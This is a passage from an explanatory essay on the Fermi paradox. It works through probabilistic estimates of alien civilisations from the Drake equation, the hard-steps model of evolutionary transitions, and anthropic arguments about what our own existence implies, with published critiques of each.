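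The 21 percent figure also depends on all the stars in a run sharing the same nine unknown values, like the beans in the jar. If each star instead had its own nine values, drawn between 0 and 0.2, the differences would average out over 100 billion stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy would go back to e⁻¹⁰⁰.

### The mean and the median of a product

The mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. In the nine-factor example, the mean of N is therefore 100 with either method. But most runs of the simulation give a much lower number, and the median is only about 9. N is above 100 in about 18 percent of runs and below 1 in about 25 percent. A few runs with very large values, up to a possible maximum of 51,200, keep the mean at 100.

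The median is so low because a factor can reduce the logarithm of N by much more than it can increase it. A factor can be at most twice its midpoint of 0.1, which adds 0.3 to the base-10 logarithm of N, but it can also be a tenth of the midpoint, which subtracts 1, or a hundredth, which subtracts 2. The average logarithm of a number drawn evenly between 0 and 0.2 is −1.13, which is the logarithm of 0.074 rather than 0.1. Nine such factors contribute −10.2 and the 100 billion stars contribute 11, so the average logarithm of N is 0.8, which corresponds to an N of about 6. The median is slightly higher because the logarithms have a longer tail on the low side.

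Each additional factor of this kind multiplies the mean by 0.1 but the typical value by 0.074, so the ratio between them grows as we add conditions. To judge whether an empty galaxy should surprise us, we need the probability that N is small, which we can't get from either figure alone.

### From the toy case to the Drake equation

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord made two estimates for the real Galaxy. For the first, they collected published estimates of each factor in the Drake equation and, in each run, drew one at random for each factor. A run might combine one scientist's figure for the origin of life with another's for the lifetime of civilisations. N was below 1 in 30 percent of runs. Sandberg's online summary, which has the same title as the paper, gives a median of about 100 civilisations and an 8 percent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

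One objection is that mixing guesses only produces another guess. Sandberg replies that the published figures are probably too optimistic, since sceptics write fewer papers on the subject, and that even these figures leave a substantial chance of an empty galaxy. He adds that random mixing breaks up scientists' possibly unconscious habit of choosing values that lead to a total they favour. But mixing also creates combinations of values that nobody has defended. The 30 percent figure is therefore more useful as a test of whether the field's own numbers imply a paradox than as an estimate of N.

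For the second estimate, they chose their own ranges:

| Factor | Range |
|---|---|
| R∗, stars formed per year | 1 to 100 |
| fp, fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| ne, suitable planets per star with planets | 0.1 to 1 |
| fl, fraction of those on which life appears | Separate model |
| fi, fraction of those with intelligence | 0.001 to 1 |
| fc, fraction of those that are detectable | 0.01 to 1 |
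| L, years for which they are detectable | 100 to 10 billion |

For every factor except fl, the model treats each order of magnitude within the range as equally likely. The range for ne excludes nearly all of the low values that the Rare Earth hypothesis implies. Sandberg notes that Rare Earth arguments can put this factor below 10⁻¹², but he thinks recent work has moved away from them, and including such low values made little difference to the conclusions. If N is small in this model, the main reason is biology rather than a shortage of planets like Earth.

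The mean of N was 27 million, but the median was 0.32. In 52 percent of runs N was below 1, and in 38 percent the expected number for the whole observable universe was below 1. Someone who looked only at the mean would expect a crowded galaxy, even though 90 percent of the mean comes from the one run in eight in which L is above a billion years.

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord treat an N below 1 as meaning that we are alone. This approximation makes little difference here because the ranges are so wide that N is seldom close to 1.

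### A model for the origin of life

Most of the result comes from fl. Instead of guessing this fraction directly, the three researchers start from the rate at which life begins:

fl = 1 − e^(−λVt)

Here λ is the number of times life begins per unit of volume per year, V is the volume of suitable material on a planet, and t is the number of years available. Their product, λVt, is the expected number of times life begins on the planet, and the formula gives the chance that it begins at least once.

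They give λVt a log-normal distribution, which means its logarithm follows a bell curve. The curve is centred on λVt = 1 with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, so λVt falls outside the range from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁵⁰ about a third of the time.

When λVt is well above 1, life appears on nearly every suitable planet, whether the value is 10 or 10⁴⁰. When it is far below 1, fl is almost equal to λVt and can be extremely small. Most runs therefore put fl close to either 0 or 1. In nearly half the runs, life appears on more than 99 percent of suitable planets, and in about a third, it appears on fewer than one in 10²⁰. The fraction lies between 1 and 99 percent in only about 2 percent of runs. Kipping and Lewis's comparison with beakers of water gives a separate reason to expect this pattern.

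Sandberg defends the enormous spread by looking at each part of λVt. The available time is uncertain by three orders of magnitude, from 10 million to 10 billion years. The volume is uncertain by more than 20 orders of magnitude, because life could have started throughout an ocean or only in tiny pockets of brine in ice. The rate λ could be uncertain by more than 100 orders of magnitude. If life required a long chain of molecules to fall into the right order by chance, each extra link would make success many times less likely. But chemistry might have some easy route that nobody has found.

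To see how much this factor contributes, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord left only fl uncertain and set all the others to their most optimistic values. The chance that we are alone was still 41 percent for the Galaxy and 32 percent for the observable universe. With those values, N is 10¹² × fl, so we are alone in the Galaxy if life begins on fewer than one suitable planet in a trillion. One in a trillion is close to the centre of a distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

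The 41 percent therefore depends heavily on where they put the centre. Moving it down by one standard deviation would raise the figure to about 78 percent, and moving it up by one would lower the figure to about 11 percent. No measurement shows that the centre should be at 1. Sandberg considers the choice generous to optimists, because in half the distribution life is nearly universal, and in some of it life starts within minutes in any suitable puddle.

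The modelling-software company Lumina rebuilt the calculation in *Where is everybody?*, and the results depend heavily on the model chosen for fl. Lumina found that the paper describes two versions of this model. The second gives time, volume and rate their own ranges, with the rate running from 10⁻¹⁸⁸ to 10¹⁵. Most of that range lies far below the level at which life would be common, and the chance that N is below 1 rises to 84 percent. Lumina considers both versions too extreme. When it fixed fl at 16 percent and kept the uncertainty in the other factors, the chance was 17 percent. A mild distribution for fl, averaging 9 percent, gave 23 percent. An empty galaxy therefore remains fairly likely even if life begins easily.

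Lumina could not reproduce the paper's 52 percent with the first version and got 48 percent instead. Baak and Snoek also found 48 percent for the Galaxy, and 26 percent for the observable universe instead of 38. They noticed that the original distribution has an unusually flat tail. The results probably differ because of a difference in units. Lumina's model uses a standard deviation of 50 natural-logarithm units, which is only about 22 orders of magnitude. Using 22 instead of 50 gives almost exactly the lower figures.

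The fraction of life-bearing planets that produce intelligence, fi, may be just as uncertain. Sandberg points out that almost all life on Earth uses the same genetic system, which has barely changed over an enormous number of cell divisions. Other systems might be too rigid to produce complex organisms. If those systems also arise much more easily than ours, the universe could be full of life that never develops intelligence. The paper's range of 0.001 to 1 for fi is only an illustration, and Sandberg thinks a range of 100 orders of magnitude could be justified.

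If fi also had a half chance of being negligible, independently of fl, we would be alone in the Galaxy in roughly three-quarters of runs. With ten such factors, we would almost certainly be alone. Admitting ignorance about more factors would then make us more confident that we are alone, which suggests that something has gone wrong.

### Does more uncertainty always mean fewer civilisations?

In *The Fermi Paradox has not been dissolved*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, James Fodor (2020) objects that widening the range of a fraction can make an outcome look rarer even though we have learned nothing about it. This happens because a fraction can't be greater than 1 but can be as small as we like. Suppose we think a fraction lies between 0.01 and 1, with every order of magnitude equally likely. Its median is 0.1 and its mean about 0.2. If we then decide it might be as low as 0.0001,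 we can't balance this by allowing it to be as high as 100, so the median falls to 0.01 and the mean to about 0.1.

Fodor gives an example in which the effect is perverse. If scientists realised that life could encode genetic information in other ways, they would be less sure about fl and might widen its range. That would lower the estimate, even though another possible route to life can only make life more likely.

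A commenter on Fodor's essay replied that multiplication is not the problem, because a model should add the probability of an alternative route, as in the example of the stable climate. Suppose there are two possible chemical routes to life, each with a 50% chance of being easy and a 50% chance of being practically impossible. If these chances are independent, the probability that life is practically impossible is 25%, compared with 50% for a single route.

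The reply answers the objection to multiplying but not the objection to how people choose ranges. λ covers every route to life in principle, but Sandberg, Drexler and Ord gave it a single broad distribution instead of building it up from separate routes, so the model cannot show how much extra routes would raise the chance of life. The asymmetry is real, however. The fraction of planets where life begins could be as low as one in 10⁴⁰ but cannot exceed 1, and a model that ignored this would be wrong.

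Fodor also objects that the paper treats fl differently from every other factor and gives no clear reason for choosing a standard deviation of 50. He tried giving fl the same kind of range as the others, based on published estimates without a few outliers. He then ran a model with his preferred values, which put fl between 0.01 and 1 and allow up to 100 habitable bodies per star, because moons might also support life. The table compares the main results, with "alone" meaning an expected number below 1.

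| Model | Treatment of fl | Alone in Galaxy | Alone in observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, main model | Log-normal | 52% | 38% |
| Fodor, rebuild of main model | Log-normal | 47% | 26% |
| Fodor, narrower fl | Same kind of range as other factors | 50% | 0.004% |
| Fodor, preferred values | 0.01 to 1 | 6% | Practically 0 |

Fodor concludes that the paper's main effect vanishes without its unusual treatment of fl. That is true for the observable universe, which has so many stars that only an extremely small factor can make us alone in it. In this model, only fl can be that small. But for the Galaxy, narrowing fl left the chance of being alone at about a half, and it fell to 6 percent only after Fodor also changed most of the other factors. In another run, he spread the factors evenly, by order of magnitude, over the values in the literature, and the chance rose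 to 96 percent for the Galaxy and 51 percent for the observable universe.

Finally, Fodor objects to the sources of the lowest published estimates. He could check six of them and reports that the paper had misstated four. One, from 1980, was a combined figure for fl, fi and fc, based on the absence of alien probes. Using that figure would be circular, because the exercise is meant to find out whether the absence of aliens should surprise us. Another source gave 10 percent, and only as an illustration. Fodor found no scientific basis for any of the very low values, though he did not check the high ones.

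These errors weaken the 30 percent figure from the published estimates. They don't affect the 52 percent figure, which comes from ranges that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord chose themselves.

### Which side has to defend its range?

Fodor found that one extremely uncertain factor drives the result, but that alone is not an objection, because the paper's argument is that one such factor is enough. The Fermi paradox arises only if we confidently expect the Galaxy to contain other civilisations. Anyone who accepts a 20 percent chance that some factor is tiny cannot be that confident, whatever they think about the other factors.

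Restoring the paradox would require showing that no factor can be very small. Fodor's lower limit of 0.01 for fl would largely achieve this, but it needs its own evidence, and he relies mainly on how early life appeared on Earth. Brewer and colleagues describe that as weak evidence if every order of magnitude for the rate of life's origin was equally plausible beforehand, because moderately low rates remain possible. Fodor says he cannot defend his values with great confidence, only that they are no less defensible than the paper's.

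Even with his preferred values, an empty galaxy is only mildly surprising. Its probability is 6 percent, or about one in 17, far higher than the 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ in the nine-factor example.

Some scientists still set high minimum values for the factors without much argument. Bertolami (2025), in *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology*, takes each of Drake's conditional probabilities to be between 0.1 and 1, partly because complex life develops from simple life and civilisations from complex life. But a stage can be necessary for the next one without making it likely, just as buying a lottery ticket is necessary for winning but still leaves only a tiny chance of it.

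### A credible possibility

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord claim only that "we could be alone", as Sandberg puts it, and do not conclude that complex life is rare. Sandberg accepts the description "armchair astrobiology". Their 52 percent is how confident someone with their assumptions should be, and new evidence about the origin of life would change it. In nearly half of their runs, life appears on almost every suitable planet. The result therefore counts equally against being sure that the Galaxy is full of civilisations and being sure that it is empty.

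They also calculated how much the lack of any sign of aliens should change the 52 percent. The answer depends on what we think we would have noticed:

| What the silence rules out | Chance that N is below 1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 52% |
| Detectable civilisations among about 1,000 stars | 53% |
| Civilisations within about 60 light-years | 57% |
| Civilisations that have re-engineered whole galaxies | 66% |
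| Civilisations that have settled the Galaxy | 99.6% |

The values in the first few rows barely change because astronomers have searched so little of the Galaxy. The value in the last row changes a great deal because, if civilisations tend to spread, even one that began early should have reached us by now. The 99.6 percent figure is only as reliable as the assumption that civilisations tend to spread.

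The silence lowers the estimate of N, mostly by lowering the estimates of the most uncertain factors. If the logarithms of the factors follow bell curves, the estimate of each logarithm shifts in proportion to the square of its standard deviation. The origin of life is uncertain by 100 orders of magnitude or more, and the lifetime of civilisations by about seven. Silence is therefore mainly evidence that life or intelligence seldom arises, and only slight evidence that civilisations destroy themselves. Sandberg notes that this could reverse if the early factors were uncertain by less than seven orders of magnitude in total. In Fodor's preferred model, fl and fi together span only six, so silence would be stronger evidence about how long civilisations last.

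The dispute over these numbers continued in 2026, when Baak and Snoek argued that humanity's existence rules out the lowest part of the distribution. This would cut their 26 percent for the observable universe to 2.4 percent.

A second new analysis, *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (Spahn and Teufl, 2026), examines whether we should have heard from anyone yet. It models planets that pass through four stages: no life, primitive life, intelligent life and a "Space Age" in which a civilisation can send and receive signals. Extinctions can send a planet back to an earlier stage. In the model, contact happens if a signal from within 500 light-years reaches Earth during the roughly 65 years in which we could have detected it.

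They drew eight of the model's parameters at random from wide ranges, 100,000 times for each assumption about how many stars have a habitable planet. If 10 percent of stars have one, the median chance of contact was below 7 percent. If 60 percent have one, it was below 42 percent. They then kept only the runs in which planets take about as long as Earth did to reach the Space Age and civilisations last at least 100 years on average. The medians fell to below 1 percent and about 5 percent, respectively. Most runs gave a chance of contact close to either 0 or 1, so the median hides much of the pattern, as it does in Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's model.

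Spahn and Teufl reach this result without making life extremely rare. In their model, life takes at most 10 billion years on average to begin on a habitable planet. In one worked example, about 99 percent of habitable planets around Sun-like stars have life by the middle of the star's lifetime. In the model, we hear nothing because civilisations are too far away or too short-lived. It assumes that no civilisation spreads to other stars and that Space Ages last between 10 and 10,000 years on average, whereas Sandberg, Drexler and Ord allow up to 10 billion. Longer lifetimes or a larger detection distance would make contact more likely, but under the model's assumptions silence is likely even in a galaxy where most habitable planets have life.

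## What if the rare events must happen in order and in limited time?

Some of the factors in the argument are fixed when a planet forms, such as whether it has a large moon. Others depend on events that take time, and a planet stays habitable for a limited time. In 1983, Brandon Carter proposed what is now called the hard-steps model. It assumes that intelligent life requires several evolutionary transitions in a fixed order, and that some are "hard", meaning that they would take, on average, much longer than the planet stays habitable. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter, 2007) illustrates the idea with a die. Throwing two sixes in a row is easy with hundreds of throws but hard with a dozen.

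### The chance of finishing in time

Suppose a step happens at a constant average rate of λ per year once it becomes possible. Its average waiting time is 1/λ years, and if λT is small, the chance that it happens within T years is about λT.

If n such steps could happen in any order, the chance that all of them happen within T years would be the product of their separate chances, λ₁T × λ₂T × … × λₙT. But n events can occur in n! different orders (n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and only one order is right. All the orders are about equally likely, so we divide by n!:

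P ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × Tⁿ / n!

Suppose there are five steps, each with an average wait of 100 billion years, and the planet is habitable for 5 billion years. Each λT is 0.05, and 0.05⁵ is about 3 in 10 million. Dividing by 5!, or 120, gives 2.6 in a billion. The division is needed because the steps share one window. If the first step takes three billion years, only two billion are left for the other four.

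If the Galaxy has 60 billion habitable-zone planets, as Frank and Sullivan estimate, about 160 would complete all five steps. If each step took ten times as long on average, the chance would be 100,000 times smaller, and the expected number of planets completing all five would be 0.0016. Doubling the habitable period would multiply the chance by 2⁵, or 32.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) points out that the same mathematics describes cancer. A cell typically needs six or seven rare mutations to become cancerous, so the risk rises as a power of age. Any one cell is very unlikely to acquire them all in a lifetime, but a person has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40 percent of people develop cancer.

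### Why the steps tend to be evenly spaced

Suppose there are two hard steps, one with an average wait of 100 billion years and the other with an average wait of 100 trillion. On the few planets where both happen within 5 billion years, the two steps take about the same average time, 1.7 billion years each, and about 1.7 billion years remain afterwards.

This is because a hard step is about equally likely to happen at any moment in the window. Its difficulty affects how many planets succeed, but hardly affects when the steps happen on those that do. On successful planets, the times of the steps are like n points placed at random on a line of length T. The points divide the line into n + 1 intervals with an average length of T/(n + 1).

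The steps are evenly spaced only on average. With five steps in 5 billion years, the six intervals average 0.83 billion years each, but the longest averages about two billion years and the shortest 0.14 billion.

We therefore cannot infer from Earth's history how hard each step was, but we might be able to infer how many there were. The time left after the last step should be about T/(n + 1). When Carter proposed the model, he assumed that Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned hydrogen, about 10 billion years. Humans had appeared near the halfway point, which suggested one or two hard steps. Later climate models suggested that the brightening Sun would make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in about a billion years. Carter then raised his estimate to between four and eight.

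These estimates are rough. Hanson and colleagues assumed a window of 5.4 billion years with 1.1 billion left, which gives about four steps. When they instead used the 0.4 billion years before life appeared as the typical interval, they got more than 12.

Carter had a broader reason for believing in hard steps. How long evolution takes to produce observers and how long a star lasts depend on unrelated processes, so the two times would probably differ greatly. If evolution usually took much less time than a star lasts, we should have appeared when Earth was young. If it usually takes much longer, most planets never produce observers, and those that do tend to produce them late. Earth fits the second case, provided that nothing else delayed us.

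### What do the dates of Earth's transitions show?

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) chose the transitions and estimated their rates, whereas Carter had assumed that the steps were hard and estimated their number. Their main version puts Earth's first habitable conditions at 4.2 billion years ago, followed by four transitions: the origin of life 3.8 billion years ago, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus) 1.8 billion years ago, sexual reproduction 1.2 billion years ago, and intelligence at present.

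For each transition, they considered average waiting times from a few minutes to 10¹⁹ years and treated every order of magnitude as equally plausible. They then updated these ranges using the dates, taking into account that nobody could study the dates unless every transition had happened in time. The table shows the probability that a planet's chance of completing all the transitions exceeds various levels.

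| Transitions | Above 1%, before using the dates | Above 1%, after | Above 10⁻¹², after | Above 10⁻²⁴, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 42% | 2.6% | 25% | 68% |
| Life, eukaryotes, intelligence | 27% | 0.2% | 6% | 30% |
| All four | 18% | 0.03% | 1.4% | 11% |

With all four transitions, there is an 89 percent probability that the chance per planet is below 10⁻²⁴, low enough that we would almost certainly be alone in the observable universe.

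The dates are strong evidence against short waiting times. If eukaryotes usually took ten million years to evolve, a delay of two billion would be extraordinary. But the dates hardly distinguish a wait of a trillion years from one of 10¹⁹ years, since either would produce the same pattern on the few successful planets. The probability of such extreme values therefore comes from the range that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chose, so Lacki's question about where a range should end also applies. Adding transitions also lowers the result even before accounting for the dates, as the first column of percentages shows.

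They calculated how much narrower the range would have to be to change their conclusion. With three transitions, they would have to cap the average wait at about 40 billion years to get even a 10 percent probability that a planet's chance of success exceeded one in ten. They consider such a limit unrealistic, because a transition might require a rare combination of many molecular or genetic changes. But that possibility does not show that any of the four transitions required one.

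### Does life's early start mean that life is likely?

Life appeared early in Earth's history. The oldest fossils date from about 3.7 billion years ago, within 700 million years of the first oceans. In 2002, the astronomers Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis argued that life would probably not have begun so soon if its origin were very unlikely. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that the chance of life arising on a suitable planet is above 13 percent. Brewer replied in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) that the early start is some evidence that life is common but doesn't rule out that it began only once in the universe.

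Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, explain why life's early start here is limited evidence that life arises quickly. If intelligence takes billions of years to evolve, observers can exist only on planets where life began early enough. Suppose life had to begin within three billion years for us to be here now, and it began within the first 0.2 billion. If life arises quickly, we would expect this. If it arises extremely slowly, its start on a planet with observers is about equally likely to fall anywhere in the three billion years, so the chance of such an early start is 0.2/3, or one in 15. The early start therefore favours a quick origin by 15 to 1.

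Those were Spiegel and Turner's optimistic dates. With their conservative dates, life took 0.8 billion of the available 0.9 billion years to appear, and the ratio was only 1.1 to 1. Even a ratio of 15 to 1 would not persuade someone with good reason to think a quick origin a thousand times less likely than a slow one.

A newer date for early life has strengthened the case for a quick origin. *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020) jointly estimated the rates at which life and intelligence arise, and found that the fossils favour a quick origin by at least 2.8 to 1. A later study dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago. Using that date, *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025) raised the ratio to 13 to 1, above the usual threshold of 10 to 1 for strong evidence.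 Kipping cautions that the new date may be wrong and that planets with conditions like Earth's may be rare.

The ratio also depends on how many hard steps came after life began. Kipping's calculation has only one later step, the evolution of intelligence. If five hard steps had to follow, life would have to start early on any planet with observers, even if it usually took a long time to start. Extending the calculation to five later steps reduces the ratio to between 4:1 and 5:1.

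A quick origin of life would remove only one of the small factors. Kipping's 2020 analysis found odds of 3 to 2, only slightly better than even, that intelligence rarely evolves.

### Why aren't we on a longer-lived planet?

If there were many hard steps, a little more time would greatly raise the chance of completing them. The smallest stars, red dwarfs, can shine for a trillion years. In the example with five steps of 100 billion years each, about 97 percent of planets that stayed habitable for a trillion years would complete the steps, compared with 2.6 in a billion of those with Earth's window.

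A planet's size should also matter, because more living material gives a rare innovation more chances to occur. With five hard steps, a planet with twice as much biological activity would be 32 times as likely to succeed. In *Searching For Eden* (2020), Robin Hanson argues that successful planets should therefore tend to be large and long-lived. Earth is neither, which he considers difficult to reconcile with even five hard steps.

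The universe is only 13.8 billion years old, so no red dwarf has yet existed for a trillion years. But that makes our early arrival puzzling. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99 percent of advanced life should appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years. They suggest that expanding civilisations will soon fill the universe and prevent later ones from arising. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues instead predict that some other problem makes planets of red dwarfs at least 10,000 times less suitable than Earth. Work by Scherf, Lammer and Sproß on how small stars strip away atmospheres somewhat supports that explanation.

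Hanson also proposes that some steps may get only one try. A step that can be retried, which he calls "try-try", has a chance of happening every year. A "try-once" step succeeds or fails immediately, and a planet that fails can never recover. For example, a planet might form with too little water and have no way to get more. If one-try steps have a combined probability q and fixed delays use up D years, the formula becomes:

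P ≈ q × λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × (T − D)ⁿ / n!

Here n counts only the hard steps that can be retried. A longer window does not raise q, so one-try steps can make success rare without favouring long-lived planets. One-try steps also don't have to be spread through a planet's history. Hanson doubts that they account for more than half of the total difficulty, so he takes seriously the idea that life passed some of its hard steps on an earlier planet and reached Earth inside rock.

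### Must an event that happened once be improbable?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) presented the strongest challenge to the model in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They examined five popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, eukaryotic cells, animals and humans. Each appears to have happened only once, which many biologists take as a sign that it was improbable. Eyes, by contrast, may have evolved about 40 times.

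A transition may look unique because the other cases died out. Plants and algae inherited their photosynthetic structures from a cell that absorbed a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. But an amoeba called *Paulinella chromatophora* acquired similar structures independently about 100 million years ago. Scientists know of only three photosynthetic species in its group, and if these had died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have known about them. Mills and colleagues also cite an estimate that life could have started ten or more times, with only one line surviving.

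The first success can also prevent a second. The first organisms to use a new resource may leave no room for later competitors, or they may change the environment so much that the transition cannot happen again. For example, life probably began in an atmosphere without oxygen, and photosynthesis later added oxygen to it. In either case, a transition that was likely to happen once could be very unlikely to happen again.

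Mills and colleagues propose that humans arrived late because the environment had to change first. Oxygen was almost absent from the air until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago and did not stabilise near its modern level until about 400 million years ago. They estimate that people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level, so the air has reliably been suitable for humans for only the last 9 percent of Earth's history. Eukaryotes need far less, but they too probably could not have appeared before oxygen first rose.

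On this view, each transition could have been fairly likely once conditions allowed it, and the long waits were mainly delays in the formula's D. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. If photosynthesis or the build-up of oxygen was itself improbable, there would still be hard steps. It is also unclear how much oxygen the first animals needed, and therefore whether a lack of it held them back.

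### The replies

Carter had already answered the objection about oxygen in 2007, arguing that living things produced the oxygen, so its rise could itself have been the result of a hard step. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version in which two late transitions, including intelligence, could not happen until conditions were suitable. This made fast rates more plausible, but they still found a probability of more than 60 percent that the chance of intelligent life was below one in a trillion. That figure again depends on the very long waiting times they allowed.

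In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson accepts that any single transition might have waited for the environment to change, but objects that this would not explain why the major transitions are fairly evenly spaced, or why the gaps between them are similar to the time Earth has left.

The even spacing is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. According to Mills and colleagues, the gaps between their five candidates differ by a factor of only two or three. But if five hard steps happened at random times, the four gaps would be within a factor of three of one another only about one time in ten, so Earth's history is more regular than the model would usually produce. Researchers have also used even spacing to choose the candidates, so finding it afterwards is little support for the model. Mills and colleagues have more difficulty explaining the match with the time left, although it is a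 single coincidence between two rough dates.

Hanson also objects that if no step is hard, we need another reason why the sky looks empty. Either a very large obstacle would have to lie ahead of us, or civilisations would have to be unable to spread. Mills and colleagues point out that searches for signals have covered very little of the Galaxy, but this does not explain why no spreading civilisation has reached us.

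Watson (2025) proposes a compromise in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, combining rare biological events with slow environmental change. Oxygen-releasing photosynthesis may have been a hard step, followed by a delay of about 0.5 billion years before oxygen built up in the air. The origin of eukaryotes may have been another, followed by more than a billion years before animals spread. If the delays total 1.5 billion years of a 5.5-billion-year window, four billion remain for the hard steps. With about a billion years left, T/(n + 1) suggests three steps, and Watson estimates two or three. Success could still be unlikely with so few steps, because even one could take 10¹⁹ years on average.

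Researchers also disagree about whether Earth's steps tell us anything about other planets. In letters published in Inference (2022), Hanson argues that Earth is a random sample from the planets that produced advanced life, so its chance of success should be fairly typical of those planets. Lineweaver replies that "advanced life" just describes one species, and that we might as well ask how often Asian elephants evolve. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues argue that if there were a much easier route to intelligence, we would probably have evolved by that route. That answers part of Lineweaver's objection, but only if observers who evolved by other routes count as the same kind of observer as us.

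### What evidence would decide?

Telescopes may be able to test some of these ideas by measuring the gases in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. Mills and colleagues set out what each possibility predicts:

| What is hard? | What telescopes should find |
|---|---|
| The origin of life | Few planets with signs of life |
| Oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, or the build-up of oxygen | Perhaps many planets with microbes, but few with oxygen-rich air |
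| No step up to a civilisation like ours | Oxygen-rich air and signs of technology common on old enough planets |

Watson expects the second result. Finding many planets with oxygen produced by life would be strong evidence against his view, but the evolution of eukaryotes, animals or intelligence could still be a hard step.

Evidence that a transition happened twice would be more informative than evidence that it happened earlier than previously thought. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, even finding eukaryotes from three billion years ago would not rule out an average wait of more than a trillion years for them to evolve, but finding a second independent origin would. For the origin of life, the second case would have to be unrelated to life on Earth. Microbes on Mars might not qualify, because rocks travel between the two planets and could have carried life.

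## Does the fact that we exist tell us anything about the odds?

Earth is the only planet whose outcome we know, and it produced intelligent life. This may tell us nothing about the odds, because every observer in the universe lives on a planet that produced intelligent life, however rare such planets are. One could argue that the chance might not be as small as one in a trillion, because at those odds Earth would almost certainly have failed. But even at those odds, any observers would find themselves on a planet that had succeeded.

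The philosopher Christopher Cowie (2025), in *Optimism in the Search for Extraterrestrial Life?*, explains the first view with a bag of marbles. If we draw one marble at random and it is red, red is more likely than any other colour to be the most common in the bag. Similarly, if we picked a planet at random and found life on it, that would suggest that life is common. But if every marble turned red when touched, we would learn nothing about the rest of the bag by drawing a red one. Cowie thinks that we "drew" Earth in this second way, because we could not have found ourselves on a planet without intelligent life.

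He also objects that, on the first view, we should conclude that shoelaces are common in the Galaxy because Earth has them, and nobody concludes that. This objection is weaker. If a planet chosen at random had shoelaces, that would suggest they were common, so the problem is again that we did not choose Earth at random.

### Carter's argument

Carter (1983), in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution*, put the second view in Bayesian form. He compared two hypotheses, that life is common on habitable planets and that it is very rare. By Bayes's theorem,

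odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | common) / P(evidence | rare)

The odds compare "common" with "rare", and the two probabilities on the right are called likelihoods. Suppose "common" means that half of habitable planets develop life, "rare" means that one in a billion does, and the odds start even. If we treat Earth as a habitable planet picked at random, the likelihoods are 0.5 and 10⁻⁹, and the odds become 500 million to 1 in favour of "common".

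Carter objected that the first planet we can study is our own, which has to have life. The probability of finding life on it is 1 whether life is common or rare, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. If astronomers picked a second habitable planet at random and found life there, the likelihoods for that planet would be 0.5 and 10⁻⁹, because it could have been lifeless. The odds of 500 million to 1 would then be correct.

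Carter compared the problem to working out whether mice or rats are eating the wheat in a barn, when both are equally plausible. A trap catches a mouse. This is evidence for mice if the trap could have caught either animal, but not if it is too small for rats. He made an exception for a barn where mice are very rare, because a mousetrap there would probably stay empty, so catching a mouse would be some evidence for mice.

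### Is our existence "old evidence"?

Whitmire (2022) challenged this argument in *Abiogenesis* (the term for the origin of life from non-living matter). His objection comes from the "problem of old evidence", which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Once we know a fact, its probability is 1 whichever hypothesis is true, so the fact seems unable to support any hypothesis.

Whitmire gives the example of a coin that has landed heads three times. Suppose it is equally likely to be a fair coin or one with two heads. If we set the probability of three heads to 1 in both cases, because we have already seen them, the chance that the coin is fair stays at 1/2. That is clearly wrong. We should use the probabilities from before the tosses, which are 1/8 for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed one:

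P(fair | three heads) = (1/8 × 1/2) / (1/8 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/9

He thinks Carter made the same mistake. Before life began, Earth was a typical lifeless planet, and it was more likely to develop life if life starts easily. Life on Earth is therefore evidence that life starts easily.

*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (Whitmire, 2025) estimates the probability that life starts easily. Like Carter, Whitmire assumes that unrelated times are seldom similar. For example, of about 3,000 radioactive isotopes, only 38 have half-lives within a factor of ten of one year. The time life usually takes to start depends on chemistry, while the habitable period depends mainly on the star, so the first should be either much shorter or much longer than the second. Whitmire gives life on Earth a probability of about 1 if it is much shorter and less than 1/10 if it is much longer. If both cases were equally plausible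 beforehand, the probability that life starts easily is above 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91 percent.

In his first paper, he had reached near-certainty only because he gave an easy origin a prior probability of about 1, which assumed the conclusion. He corrected this in 2025.

The coin example shows that a fact can be evidence even if we already know it. But Carter's likelihoods equal 1 because nobody could have observed the alternative, not because we already know the outcome. Someone watching the coin would have seen any tails. By Carter's reasoning, life on a randomly chosen second planet would be evidence even if astronomers had known about it for decades. Going back to a time before the evidence doesn't help either, because we can predict before anyone sets the mousetrap that any animal in it will be a mouse.

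A larger version of the coin example shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose 1,000 contestants each toss a coin three times, and either all the coins are fair or all have two heads. A contestant who gets three heads has 8-to-1 evidence that the coins have two heads. A reporter who interviews only contestants with three heads learns nothing about the coins from meeting one, because about 125 contestants would get three heads even with fair coins.

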